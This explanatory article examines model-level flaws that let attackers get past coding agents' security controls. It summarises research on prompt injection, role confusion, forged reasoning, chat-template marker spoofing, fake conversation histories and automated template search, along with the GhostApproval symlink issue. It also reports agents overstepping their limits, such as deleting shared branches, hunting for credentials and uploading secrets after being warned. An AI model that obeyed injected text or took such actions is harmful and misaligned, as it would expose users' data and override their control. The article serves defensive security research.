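# Language model flaws that let attackers bypass a coding agent's security controls

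## How a coding agent works and which flaws belong to its model

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit code and run commands. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor are among the best known. A developer describes a job in plain language and the agent carries it out step by step, often on the developer's machine and with much of the developer's access. That access makes the agent useful, but it also means that anyone who gains influence over the agent may be able to read private keys, delete work or run their own commands.

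Vendors surround the model with security controls to prevent this. An attacker can defeat a control through an ordinary software bug, which security engineers have long experience finding and patching. An attacker can also exploit the model itself, through behaviors it learned in training or the way it splits text into units. These weaknesses can remain even when the surrounding software has no bugs.

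### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that computes dates and is failing its test. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds the model's input, checks its tool calls and runs them. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex includes the vendor's instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the file and network limits, any standing instructions the developer has saved, the current directory, and finally the request.

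From this the model produces a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the obvious request is to run the test suite. The harness checks that the tool exists, looks for a rule that permits or forbids the command, and may ask the developer for approval. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows the approval box for this case. It contains a short description of the action, the command itself, and options to allow it once, allow it from now on, or refuse.

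If the developer agrees, the harness runs the tests and appends their output to the context. The model reads the whole context again, now with the error message at the end, and issues a tool call to read the source file. It finds that the function is off by one day, then issues tool calls to edit it and rerun the tests. When they pass, the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call, and the loop ends.

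The context keeps growing as the agent works. Bolin writes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and that each new prompt begins with the previous one unchanged, which saves computation. Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version only when it becomes too long. An attacker's sentence that enters the context at the second step may therefore still be there at the fortieth.

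An outsider's text can reach the model's context in many ways, because the developer didn't write most of the text that the tools return. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents and found at least one such route in each. Source files and web pages were expected routes. Three of the agents also included a list of the project's files in every prompt, so an outsider could put text in a file's name and it would reach the context even if nobody opened the file.

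### Tokens, roles and rank

A tokenizer converts text into tokens before the language model receives it. Each token is an integer that indexes an entry in the model's vocabulary. A common word such as "test" may be a single token, while an unusual function name is split into several. The model receives everything in the context, from the vendor's instructions to the last line of the test log, as one sequence of these integers.

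The harness therefore has to label each part with a role, such as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool, to show who it comes from. In the example, the vendor's instructions have the system role, the request to fix the test has the user role, and the error message has the tool role. The chat template is the fixed format that turns these labelled messages into one stream of tokens. It marks where messages begin and end with reserved tokens, which should appear only where the template puts them.

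OpenAI publishes one such template for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message consists of a start marker, a header with the role, a marker that closes the header, the content and an end marker. The error message from the date test would arrive in a message whose header names the tool that produced the error. Another marker signals a tool call, and the software then stops generating text and runs the call. The template also has a developer role for whoever builds the application, and it puts the model's reasoning in a channel within the assistant's messages rather than giving it a separate role.

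A text's role indicates its rank as well as its origin. Training teaches the model an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text and user text outranks tool output. The gpt-oss models use a finer ranking, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the same idea as assigning every instruction an authority level and following the higher-level instruction when two conflict. If the system text forbids changes to the release scripts and the user asks for one, the model should decline. If the test log contains an instruction to delete the failing test, the model should keep to the user's request and repair the function.

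The template labels each message with its source, but the model is only taught to weigh messages by source, and no code forces it to do so.

In a prompt injection attack, untrusted text in the context makes the model act on the attacker's instructions. A comment in the date function's source file might ask AI assistants to send the project's configuration to an outside address. Lee and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker's words enter the user's input or the system prompt, from indirect injection, where they appear in material the agent consults. Indirect injection requires little from the attacker. The least capable attacker in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) can post an issue, a code comment or a web page, but has no access to the system prompt or the victim's machine. Such text succeeds partly because of role confusion,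 in which the model internally attributes text to a source other than its labelled one.

Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If 12 of 40 planted comments lead the agent to send the configuration file, the rate is 30%. The rate can vary greatly with the attacks used, the attacker's aim, the model and the harness. Maloyan and Namiot cite one test of 314 injected texts in which it ranged from 41% for attempts to gain lasting access to the machine to 84% for attempts to steal data.

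### The controls, and how far each relies on the model

Written instructions are the easiest control to add and the one that relies most on the model. A project file may tell the agent never to publish code without asking, and the model will usually comply, but the instruction gives no protection when it doesn't. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness enforces permission rules, while written instructions only influence what the model attempts.

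The harness compares each tool call with the allow and deny rules in its configuration. In Claude Code, a matching deny rule takes precedence, followed by a rule that requires asking the user for approval, then an allow rule. These checks don't depend on the model's judgement, but the model does choose how to phrase a command. Anthropic warns that a rule against a command covers the usual phrasing and is not a security boundary around the program.

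Human approval relies on the judgement of a person, who has to be paying attention and has to see accurate information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the high rate does not by itself prove carelessness, but Anthropic also describes a fatigue in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

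An approval classifier is a second model that decides whether a proposed tool call may run, so this control also relies on a model's judgement. OpenAI keeps the classifier separate from the agent's model because training a model to finish the task pushes it towards treating the security boundary as an obstacle.

The sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits which files and networks a program can reach, without relying on any model's judgement. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes what Codex can technically do, which the sandbox determines, from when it must ask for approval. By default, commands that run locally can write only inside the project and have no network access. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers Codex's own command tool, but that tools from outside servers must supply their own protection.

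### Two tests for a model-level flaw

A model-level flaw is a weakness in the model's learned behaviour or tokenizer. A harness-level flaw is an ordinary software bug or design error in the harness, which is the code around the model. A flaw is model-level if the failure remains when the harness code is correct and if changing or retraining the model changes the failure.

When the agent reads the hostile comment in the date function, the harness may do everything correctly: label the file as tool output, follow the chat template exactly and validate every tool call. If the model still tries to send the configuration file away, the flaw is in the model. A different model, or the same one after further training, will probably try this more or less often.

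*GhostApproval*, research that the security company Wiz published on July 8, 2026, gives the opposite result. It covers six coding agents: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. It describes a project file with an innocent name that is really a symbolic link, a pointer to a file elsewhere on the disk, so an approved edit to the project file changes the linked file. The approval box in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity named the harmless-looking project file. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote to the disk before offering to undo the change, and Augment showed no approval box.

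The first test is nearly enough to decide the question, because a harness that works out the real destination, shows it, and waits for an answer before writing no longer has the problem. On the second test, a better model would not have changed the approval box. In Wiz's trial of Claude Code, the model's reasoning had already identified the file as something other than its name suggested, but the box left that out. A better model might have declined to make the edit, so the model does affect how often an attack gets that far, but training it can't correct what the harness displays.

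The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated it as one and shipped fixes, and Amazon and Cursor also issued public vulnerability numbers. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected it as "outside our current threat model", arguing that the user had chosen to trust the directory at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. The Hacker News compared the responses and found that only Anthropic said this was not a bug. It also found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

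Anthropic's argument is stronger for the first consent than for the second. A tool cannot protect people from every project they decide to trust. But the approval box is there to tell the user what is about to happen, and a user who approves an edit to one file has not agreed to a change in another. Wiz makes a similar reply.

Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The published accounts contain no explanation for this discrepancy. According to Claude Code's current documentation, the rules are now stricter. Its editing tools refuse to write to a path that is itself a symbolic link, and its permission checks cover both the requested path and the real one.

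The weakness was already known. In 2025, Lee and colleagues reported that seven of the eight agents they tested mishandled symbolic links leading outside the project, and The Hacker News notes that another company, Adversa AI, published the same pattern in May 2026. Many of the other flaws in the *Takedown* study are also in the harness. Some agents ran tool calls without checking that the user had enabled the tool, and others misread compound commands. By combining such errors with injected text, Lee and colleagues ran commands of their choice in five agents and extracted data from anywhere on the machine in four, all without the user's approval.

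Some failures require both a model flaw and a design error. One agent in that study let the model state whether a command required approval, so text that swayed the model could also switch off the check. Susceptibility to such text is a flaw in the model, but relying on the model's answer was a design error that let the agent run a bad command the model had suggested.

The distinction affects how flaws are repaired. Amazon removed its GhostApproval flaw in version 1.69.0 of its language server, but model-level flaws are seldom removed so completely. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that training models to follow the instruction hierarchy reduces prompt injection without eliminating it.

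### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

An agent can do something dangerous even without an attacker. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do so in its description of auto mode, a setting in which a classifier handles approvals instead of the user.

The first reason is overeagerness: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent began deleting the copies on the shared server. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. The second reason is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection. The fourth is misalignment, in which the model pursues a goal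 of its own. When its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing misalignment in practice.

Prompt injection is the only one of the four that requires an attacker, but an attacker can make use of others. Someone who controls part of a repository can create conditions that make overeagerness or honest mistakes more likely. If the date project's setup notes present a harmful step as the normal way to get the tests running, a helpful agent may take it, even though nothing it reads looks like a hostile order. Misalignment is much harder to exploit from outside, since a comment in a source file does not give a model new goals. However, someone who can tamper with training data or model files may be able to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. To the user, the result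 could look much like misalignment.

The cause of a dangerous command matters less when a control evaluates only the action. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block such a command whichever of the four reasons produced it. However, the causes differ in which controls they weaken. Model-level flaws leave the sandbox's limits in place because the operating system enforces them regardless of the model's reasoning.

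| Class of flaw | Level | Control it chiefly weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Role confusion, which lets prompt injection succeed | Model | Written instructions |
| Data that imitates the chat template's control markers | Tokenizer, and the harness if it fails to filter | Written instructions, because the text can pass for system or user text |
| Inputs that make the agent stop, loop or produce nonsense | Model | Written instructions; the other controls can block an action but cannot supply a missing one |
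| Backdoors | Model | Written instructions, and the approval classifier if it runs on the same tampered model |
| Repository content that makes a harmful action look routine | Model | Human approval and the approval classifier |
| Misleading approval boxes, as in GhostApproval | Harness | Human approval |

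## Why models mistake untrusted text for instructions

When a coding agent obeys a hostile comment in a source file, the model may have recognized the comment as part of the file and followed it anyway. Or it may have mistaken the comment for an instruction from the developer, in which case it applied the instruction hierarchy correctly but misidentified the source. Both failures produce the same tool call, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting successful attacks. They need to measure which source the model attributes text to.

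Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built such a measure and concluded that misattribution drives prompt injection. In their account, a model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and this inference can outweigh the role label in the chat template. This would let whoever writes a web page or a code comment influence the model's inference through wording, even though the harness sets the labels.

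### How a role probe works

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from these numbers, and a role probe reads the role. Given a token's activations *h*, it returns a probability for each role *r*:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

Training sets the weights *w* and *b*, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues use five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. If the probe gives a token an 85% probability of being reasoning, the token's reasoning score is 85%. User, tool and system scores are calculated the same way.

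Ordinary conversations make poor training data for such a probe because the style of the text matches its label. Text labeled as a user message usually reads like a request, and text labeled as reasoning reads like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on these conversations could reach high accuracy from style alone, and there would be no way to tell from the accuracy.

Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and copied every passage once for each role, changing only the label around it. Because the copies contain the same words, the probe can distinguish them only by the label's effect on the activations of those words. The researchers excluded the activations of the label's own tokens, since the probe could otherwise have identified the role from the label itself. Some chat templates nest the reasoning inside the assistant's message, which pushes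 the final answer further along, so they added filler text to the other copies to prevent position from revealing the role.

They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on passages held back from training and also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data. The second test guards against a probe that has learned some quirk of the artificial passages.

### When style and label disagree

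Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. They then removed every label, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user labels, as if an attacker had pasted it into a message, the reasoning-style text scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

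The probe was trained only on how labels change activations, yet it also responded to style, both when the label was missing and when it contradicted the style. The most likely explanation is that text labelled as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning produce much the same internal state. As Ye and colleagues note, the result shows only that the two overlap along the directions the probe measures. It doesn't show whether the model acts on that overlap.

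In a test closer to a coding agent's situation, Ye and colleagues used 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. They put user-written text inside tool output, where a web page with a hidden command would appear. The text's user score stayed between 76% and 88%, and its tool score never exceeded 20%. Under its proper label, the same text had a user score of 84% to nearly 100%, so changing the label had only a small effect. Relabeling had even less effect on assistant-style text, which kept an assistant score of 85% to 98%.

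The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Probing requires access to activations, which vendors of closed models do not give outside researchers, so the evidence on the largest commercial models comes only from their behaviour.

### Forged reasoning

If a model recognizes its own reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to fake that reasoning by imitating the style. The fake would be powerful because a model normally acts on the conclusions of its reasoning without examining them again. Ye and colleagues tested this by having another language model write a paragraph, in the target's reasoning style, that concluded a forbidden request was allowed. They then attached the paragraph to the request.

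The researchers gave an agent a command shell, a workspace containing a file of secrets, and the job of summarizing a web page. They prepared 100 pages in two versions, one with a hidden command to send the secrets to an outside server and one with the same kind of hidden command followed by forged reasoning. With the command alone, the agent tried to send the secrets in 0–2% of trials on most models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. The forged paragraphs averaged a reasoning score of 84% on the probes, although they arrived as tool output. In one published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the model wrote that it should not upload secrets but uploaded them shortly afterward.

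Two variations on the attack, both tested on a standard set of 313 harmful chat requests, help to explain why it works. In one, the forged reasoning relied on absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Such a small difference is hard to explain if the models were evaluating the argument as someone else's claim.

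In the other variation, Ye and colleagues had a language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Even if rewriting weakened the arguments, that cannot account for much of the drop, because absurd arguments worked about as well as sensible ones.

They also removed individual elements of the style on gpt-oss-20b. Rewriting the fragmentary sentences as standard ones cut success from 61% to 26%. Replacing one characteristic two-word phrase cut it to 42%, and changing the pronouns cut it only to 58%.

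Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to teach models to flag this attack, so these rates will soon be out of date. They think a model that learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning has memorized one attack pattern but is no better at telling its own reasoning from a forgery. It may also come to distrust its real reasoning.

### From measured confusion to successful attacks

If role confusion causes these failures, attacks that produce more of it should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 forged-reasoning attempts, with and without the characteristic style, by the reasoning score of the forged text. The attempts succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest.

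Forged reasoning is a less common threat to coding agents than a plain command hidden in something they read. To test such commands, the researchers put the same data-theft command in 212 different framings. Some explicitly attributed the command to the user, some imitated another model's message format, and some gave no hint of a source. The researchers placed the framed commands in Wikipedia pages, ran 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, and measured the user score of the command itself before the model produced any output. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

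The user score helps predict whether an attack succeeds, even after accounting for any advantage a framing gains by naming the user. Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included both the user score and the role each framing declared, and the coefficient on the score was 6.01 (standard error 1.30). For a framing that names the user, their estimates imply that raising the score from 10% to 30% increases the predicted success rate from about 33% to 62%.

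This is good evidence of a causal link, but not proof. The measurement comes before the outcome and the command never changes, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations. However, a framing could make the command both look like user text and stand out more, and only the second effect might change the model's behavior.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, provide a partial outside check in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They tested two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on 2,000 injections each. They adapted the role probes to score how closely injected text resembled system text, then measured how well the score separated attacks from harmless prompts. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen, AUROC was 0.822 for successful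 attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On Gemma, the difference was much smaller, at 0.802 and 0.757.

The direction agrees with the role confusion account. But a different signal, how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's task, did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. Resemblance to a trusted role may be only one factor in whether an injected instruction affects the model's response.

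Probes in general also have the weakness that even an accurate one may detect information the model does not use. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions in Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model that followed the system instruction in only 10% of them. Probes could predict from the activations which instruction the model would follow with up to 97% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the activations along various probe directions to make the model follow the system instruction more often. On a subset of four conflicts, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised the rate only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while an average of four other directions raised it to 53.0%. Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed the activations, so their role directions have yet to be put to this more direct test.

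In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) reports probes that identified the source of text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy on four open models, but were mostly detecting the formatting. They were almost as accurate at the very start of the network, and their accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers. Formatting is less of a concern for Ye and colleagues' probes, which still separated the roles after the labels were removed.

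### Position and the written tool ban

The model identifies system text by its position, much as it identifies reasoning by its style. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly labelled, 100 tokens in. The system score stayed at about 5% at that point, when it should have jumped if the label determined it. Unlabelled text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. Even with the system message in its usual place at the start, the score fell quickly as the text went on.

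This matters to anyone who relies on an agent's instructions to ban a tool. Suppose the instructions say never to call the deployment tool. On this evidence, the model most readily registers the ban as system text when it appears at the top of a short system message, and less so when it comes after pages of tool definitions and project notes, even though its label is the same. Some rules in a long system message may therefore have much less force than others, and their wording doesn't show which ones.

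Ye and colleagues measured attribution here rather than behavior, and in only one model. They did link the two in a small test of 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions. The ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow (AUROC 0.74) better than the number of tokens did (AUROC 0.59).

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava complicate this explanation in a much larger behavioral study, *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). They gave 14 open models short, harmless instructions that contradicted each other, and varied each instruction's position and role without changing its wording. They scored almost 1.9 million replies. The rates below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

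When a policy placed first, in the system message, conflicted with later instructions, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time and the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which received the policy in the developer message, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained those models to rank the developer above the user, which may explain the difference, but the model families also differ in chat format and other ways.

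Putting the policy first therefore did not protect it on Qwen. Moving it to the end helped by 20 to 48 percentage points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. Models evidently also favor whatever they read most recently, and this can outweigh the system-like standing a policy loses by appearing later. The same preference helps an attacker, whose text usually enters the context after the ban.

In tool-call and file-write tasks specifically, Laddha and colleagues also found that a policy at the start of the context did worse in the system role than in a user message with the same wording and label. Every model they tested showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 49 points. The cause may be the policy's closeness to the tool definitions rather than the role itself, because the chat templates also put those definitions in the system or developer message.

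Explicit prohibitions in the prompt can evidently still work well against ordinary attempts. In one of Leong's tests, the system prompt granted read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion, while the context included text meant to cause a deletion. Across 15 models and 7,500 trials, the agents issued the forbidden call 1.76% of the time. But Leong also found that the effectiveness of defenses written into the prompt varied by model, and that an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack to beat the defense, could get past those tested on the vulnerable models.

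The developer also may not find out when a written ban fails. In Laddha and colleagues' study, models mentioned a conflict or hedged in at most 3% of the replies that chose between two conflicting instructions. A ban is worth having because it makes an unwanted tool call rarer, but if the call must never happen, the harness or sandbox has to block it.

### Content cues and structural cues

It is odd that models rely on style or position, because the correct method is simple. A model can find the source of a sentence by looking back to the last reserved token and reading the role next to it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer transformer, far smaller than any commercial model, can do this.

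They attribute the failure to what training rewards. In ordinary conversations, several methods of telling instructions from untrusted text give the right answer. A model can use content cues (the style and subject of a message) or structural cues (the markers and role names around it). The correct method uses structural cues, but so does the faulty method of trusting anything that looks like a message marker. Unless training includes conversations in which these methods give different answers, it doesn't reward the correct one over the others.

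Content cues are more reliable than they may seem, and the mathematics shows why. Suppose user messages and tool output draw on words with different frequencies. Each word *x* can then receive the score

ℓ(*x*) = log( P(*x* | user) / P(*x* | tool) )

which is positive for words more typical of users and negative for words more typical of tools. The average score of genuine user text is always above zero, and that of genuine tool text is always below. Over a long message the individual words average out, and under Edelman and colleagues' assumptions the chance of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially with the number of words the model takes into account. The same calculation favors an attacker who can write like a user. A longer imitation gives the content method more reason to be confident in the wrong answer.

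To find out which cues real models use, the researchers gave the model a prepared conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, they joined several real messages into a single message with no markers between them, so that only the content was misleading. In another, they put imitation markers around random web text, which gives no hint of its author.

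Every model was often fooled by at least one version, but which one varied by model. Gemini 3.6 Flash was often fooled by imitation markers but hardly ever by content, while GPT-5.4 was fooled by content more often than by markers. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they worded the question. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because they tried several marker styles on each model and kept the most effective one.

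Each model therefore relies on a mixture of cues rather than style alone, and the mixture varies between models and perhaps between situations. Ye and colleagues' own data support this, since the framing around the command changed the user score in their 1,000 agent attacks even though the command's style stayed the same. They describe style as the dominant cue, which may be right for the open models they probed but does not describe Gemini 3.6 Flash well.

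### Impersonating the user

An attacker does not need to know which mixture of cues a model uses, because one injection can imitate both the wording of a user's message and the markers around it. Edelman and colleagues measured how well this combined role spoofing works in AgentDojo, a published test environment where agents use tools and encounter hostile text.

A raw attack success rate would have been misleading, because a model might refuse to forward a security code no matter who asks, and that refusal wouldn't show whether it recognized the impostor. The experiment therefore included a control condition in which the real user asked for the malicious task after the ordinary one. It covered more than 100 randomly chosen pairs of tasks per model, all from AgentDojo's office workspace setting. The ratio in the last column compares how often the model obeyed the false user with how often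 it obeyed the real one.

| Model | Injected text asks | Real user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 has the second-lowest attack success rate in the table and the highest ratio. It refused most of the malicious tasks, but it refused them just as often when the real user asked, so it was responding to the tasks rather than detecting the impostor. Its ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error and does not mean that the model prefers attackers. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished the real user from the impostor to some extent.

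Refusing suspicious tasks protects a coding agent only weakly, because developers legitimately ask for many of the actions an attacker wants, such as uploading a file, changing a setting or pushing code to a server. In their second test environment, Edelman and colleagues drew the injected task from the same pool as the user's own. Five of the six models tested carried out the injected task at least 98.5% of the time, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 at 100%. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 72.5% of the time.

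These figures come from a test that favored the attacker. The researchers put the injected text into the tool output exactly as written, whereas AgentDojo normally escapes it, rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they lose their usual effect. They repeated the test on two models under stricter conditions. With AgentDojo's default output format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. With another common format, in which quotes and line breaks were escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5.

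Escaping reduced the effect but did not remove the weakness, and for Claude Opus 5 the choice of format mattered more than escaping did. The flaw is in the model, but the harness can affect how easily an attacker can exploit it.

### Training against one kind of cue

The obvious remedy is to show the model such attacks during training and reward it for resisting them. Edelman and colleagues ran a toy experiment to see what a model learns from this training.

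They built artificial conversations out of meaningless tokens. User messages and tool messages drew their tokens from different distributions, and the correct reply to a user drew on a different distribution from the correct reply to a tool. A model could therefore predict the replies well only by working out who had sent the previous message. They trained small two-layer transformers on these conversations in three stages:

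- Pretraining used mostly conversations with no markers at all. The remaining tenth had markers made of ordinary tokens, much as web text contains transcripts and scripts.
- Instruction tuning used clean conversations with genuine reserved tokens.
- Adversarial training mixed in conversations where a tool message contained user-like tokens, or the reverse, while the correct reply still followed the true role.

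After instruction tuning, the models were almost perfect on clean conversations and resisted imitation markers around otherwise normal tool text. But user-like content inside a tool message misled them, with or without imitation markers. They attended almost entirely to nearby content.

Adversarial training fixed the models' errors on misleading content but made them vulnerable to imitation markers alone, which had failed before. The models now responded to markers and role names but did not distinguish genuine markers from imitations. The combined attack still worked almost as well as before.

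This happens because the adversarial examples contained no imitation markers. On such data, a model that trusts every marker makes the same predictions as one that trusts only reserved tokens, so training cannot favor the correct model. Markers made of ordinary tokens had also been useful during pretraining. Edelman and colleagues proved that the predictions are the same for a transformer they built by hand, in which one number sets how much an imitation marker counts. Changing that number doesn't affect the model's output if the conversations contain no imitation markers. They did not prove that training would lead a real model to this solution.

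A toy model trained on meaningless tokens is weak evidence about commercial models, so the researchers ran a similar test on Qwen3.5-27B. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, then asked both copies who had sent a given passage. The attack formats in the test had not appeared in training. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
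|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of attack it had trained on, including new examples, but gained little or no resistance to the other kind. Unlike the toy models, Qwen did not become more vulnerable to imitation markers, but these already fooled it every time, so its vulnerability could not have increased.

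This may explain why some commercial models resist familiar injections but still fall for role spoofing. The explanation is plausible, but vendors do not publish enough about their training data to check it. Even so, a good score against content-based injections is no evidence that a model resists structural ones. Training on both kinds might work better, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist every attack they describe. But they doubt that adding cases to the training data one at a time would guarantee resistance to attacks not yet included.

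### Obeying text without mistaking its source

Role confusion does not explain every successful injection. Leong ran agents on ten hosted models and placed file-deletion requests in their stored memory, under system prompts that did not forbid deletion. Agents on all ten models carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. The request may still have sounded like it came from a user, but Leong did not measure this. A simpler explanation is that an agent will act on a plausible request from anywhere in its context when no instruction forbids it.

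Some models also recognize the danger and go ahead anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of Qwen3-8B, a small older model. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which a probe indicated that the model had registered an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action. This behavior is far from universal. When Leong told agents to reflect before acting, only 25 of 509 deletions came with any stated doubt. But when it does happen, the model's mistake is to obey, which it could do even if it always knew who had written each line.

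## How tokenization lets data imitate control markers

On many open-weight models, an attacker can insert a real message marker by writing the right characters, because the tokenizer converts them into the same reserved token that the chat template uses. The model then receives the same integer that it receives at a genuine message boundary. This is more reliable than imitating a marker in ordinary text, which works only if the model treats the imitation as real.

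Suppose the log of the failing date test contains the characters of the marker that opens a new message. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, that marker has twelve characters. The tokenizer can match the whole string to an entry in its table of reserved tokens and output one integer, or it can treat the string as ordinary text and output six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same twelve characters, so the log file, the request to the server and the audit record look the same.

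The attacker controls only the characters. Tokenization happens on the server that runs the model, so the server's operator decides whether a marker written in those characters becomes a reserved token or ordinary text. Common defaults produce the reserved token, which helps the attacker. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that vLLM, a widely used program for serving open-weight models, does this to a marker inside a tool result. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models and found that all of them converted a marker typed into a user message. Some hosted services reject messages that contain reserved strings, so the problem mainly concerns people who run open-weight models themselves.

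### How much a forged template helps an attacker

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured the effect on agents by hiding instructions in tool results. They first used plain text with an attention-grabbing opening, then put the text inside a forged template that made the opening look like system text and the instruction look like a user's request. On AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking tasks, the forged template raised the average attack success rate on six open-weight models from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned tool result, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

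The increase varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, the rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 6.1% to 19.3% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to Grok-2's template, which has little more than a light separator between roles. If they are right, the clear markers that help a model keep its messages apart are also more useful to an attacker who forges them.

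Forged markers also let an attacker fake a conversation history. A tool result arrives in one piece, so the attacker cannot persuade the agent over several exchanges. But the result can contain a conversation in which the user has already justified the request and the assistant has already agreed. On InjecAgent, attacks using these conversations succeeded 52.33% of the time on average, compared with about 8% when plain role names replaced the markers.

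Chang and colleagues relied on published templates. Developers of closed models keep their templates secret, although plain-text imitations of other models' markers also work on some of these models. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for templates that work on closed models. Its system, Phantom, generates many variants of public templates, and a small language model compresses each into a short list of numbers so that similar templates lie close together. Phantom then searches this space with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict which point is most worth trying next. It only needs to send queries to a model and read the replies.

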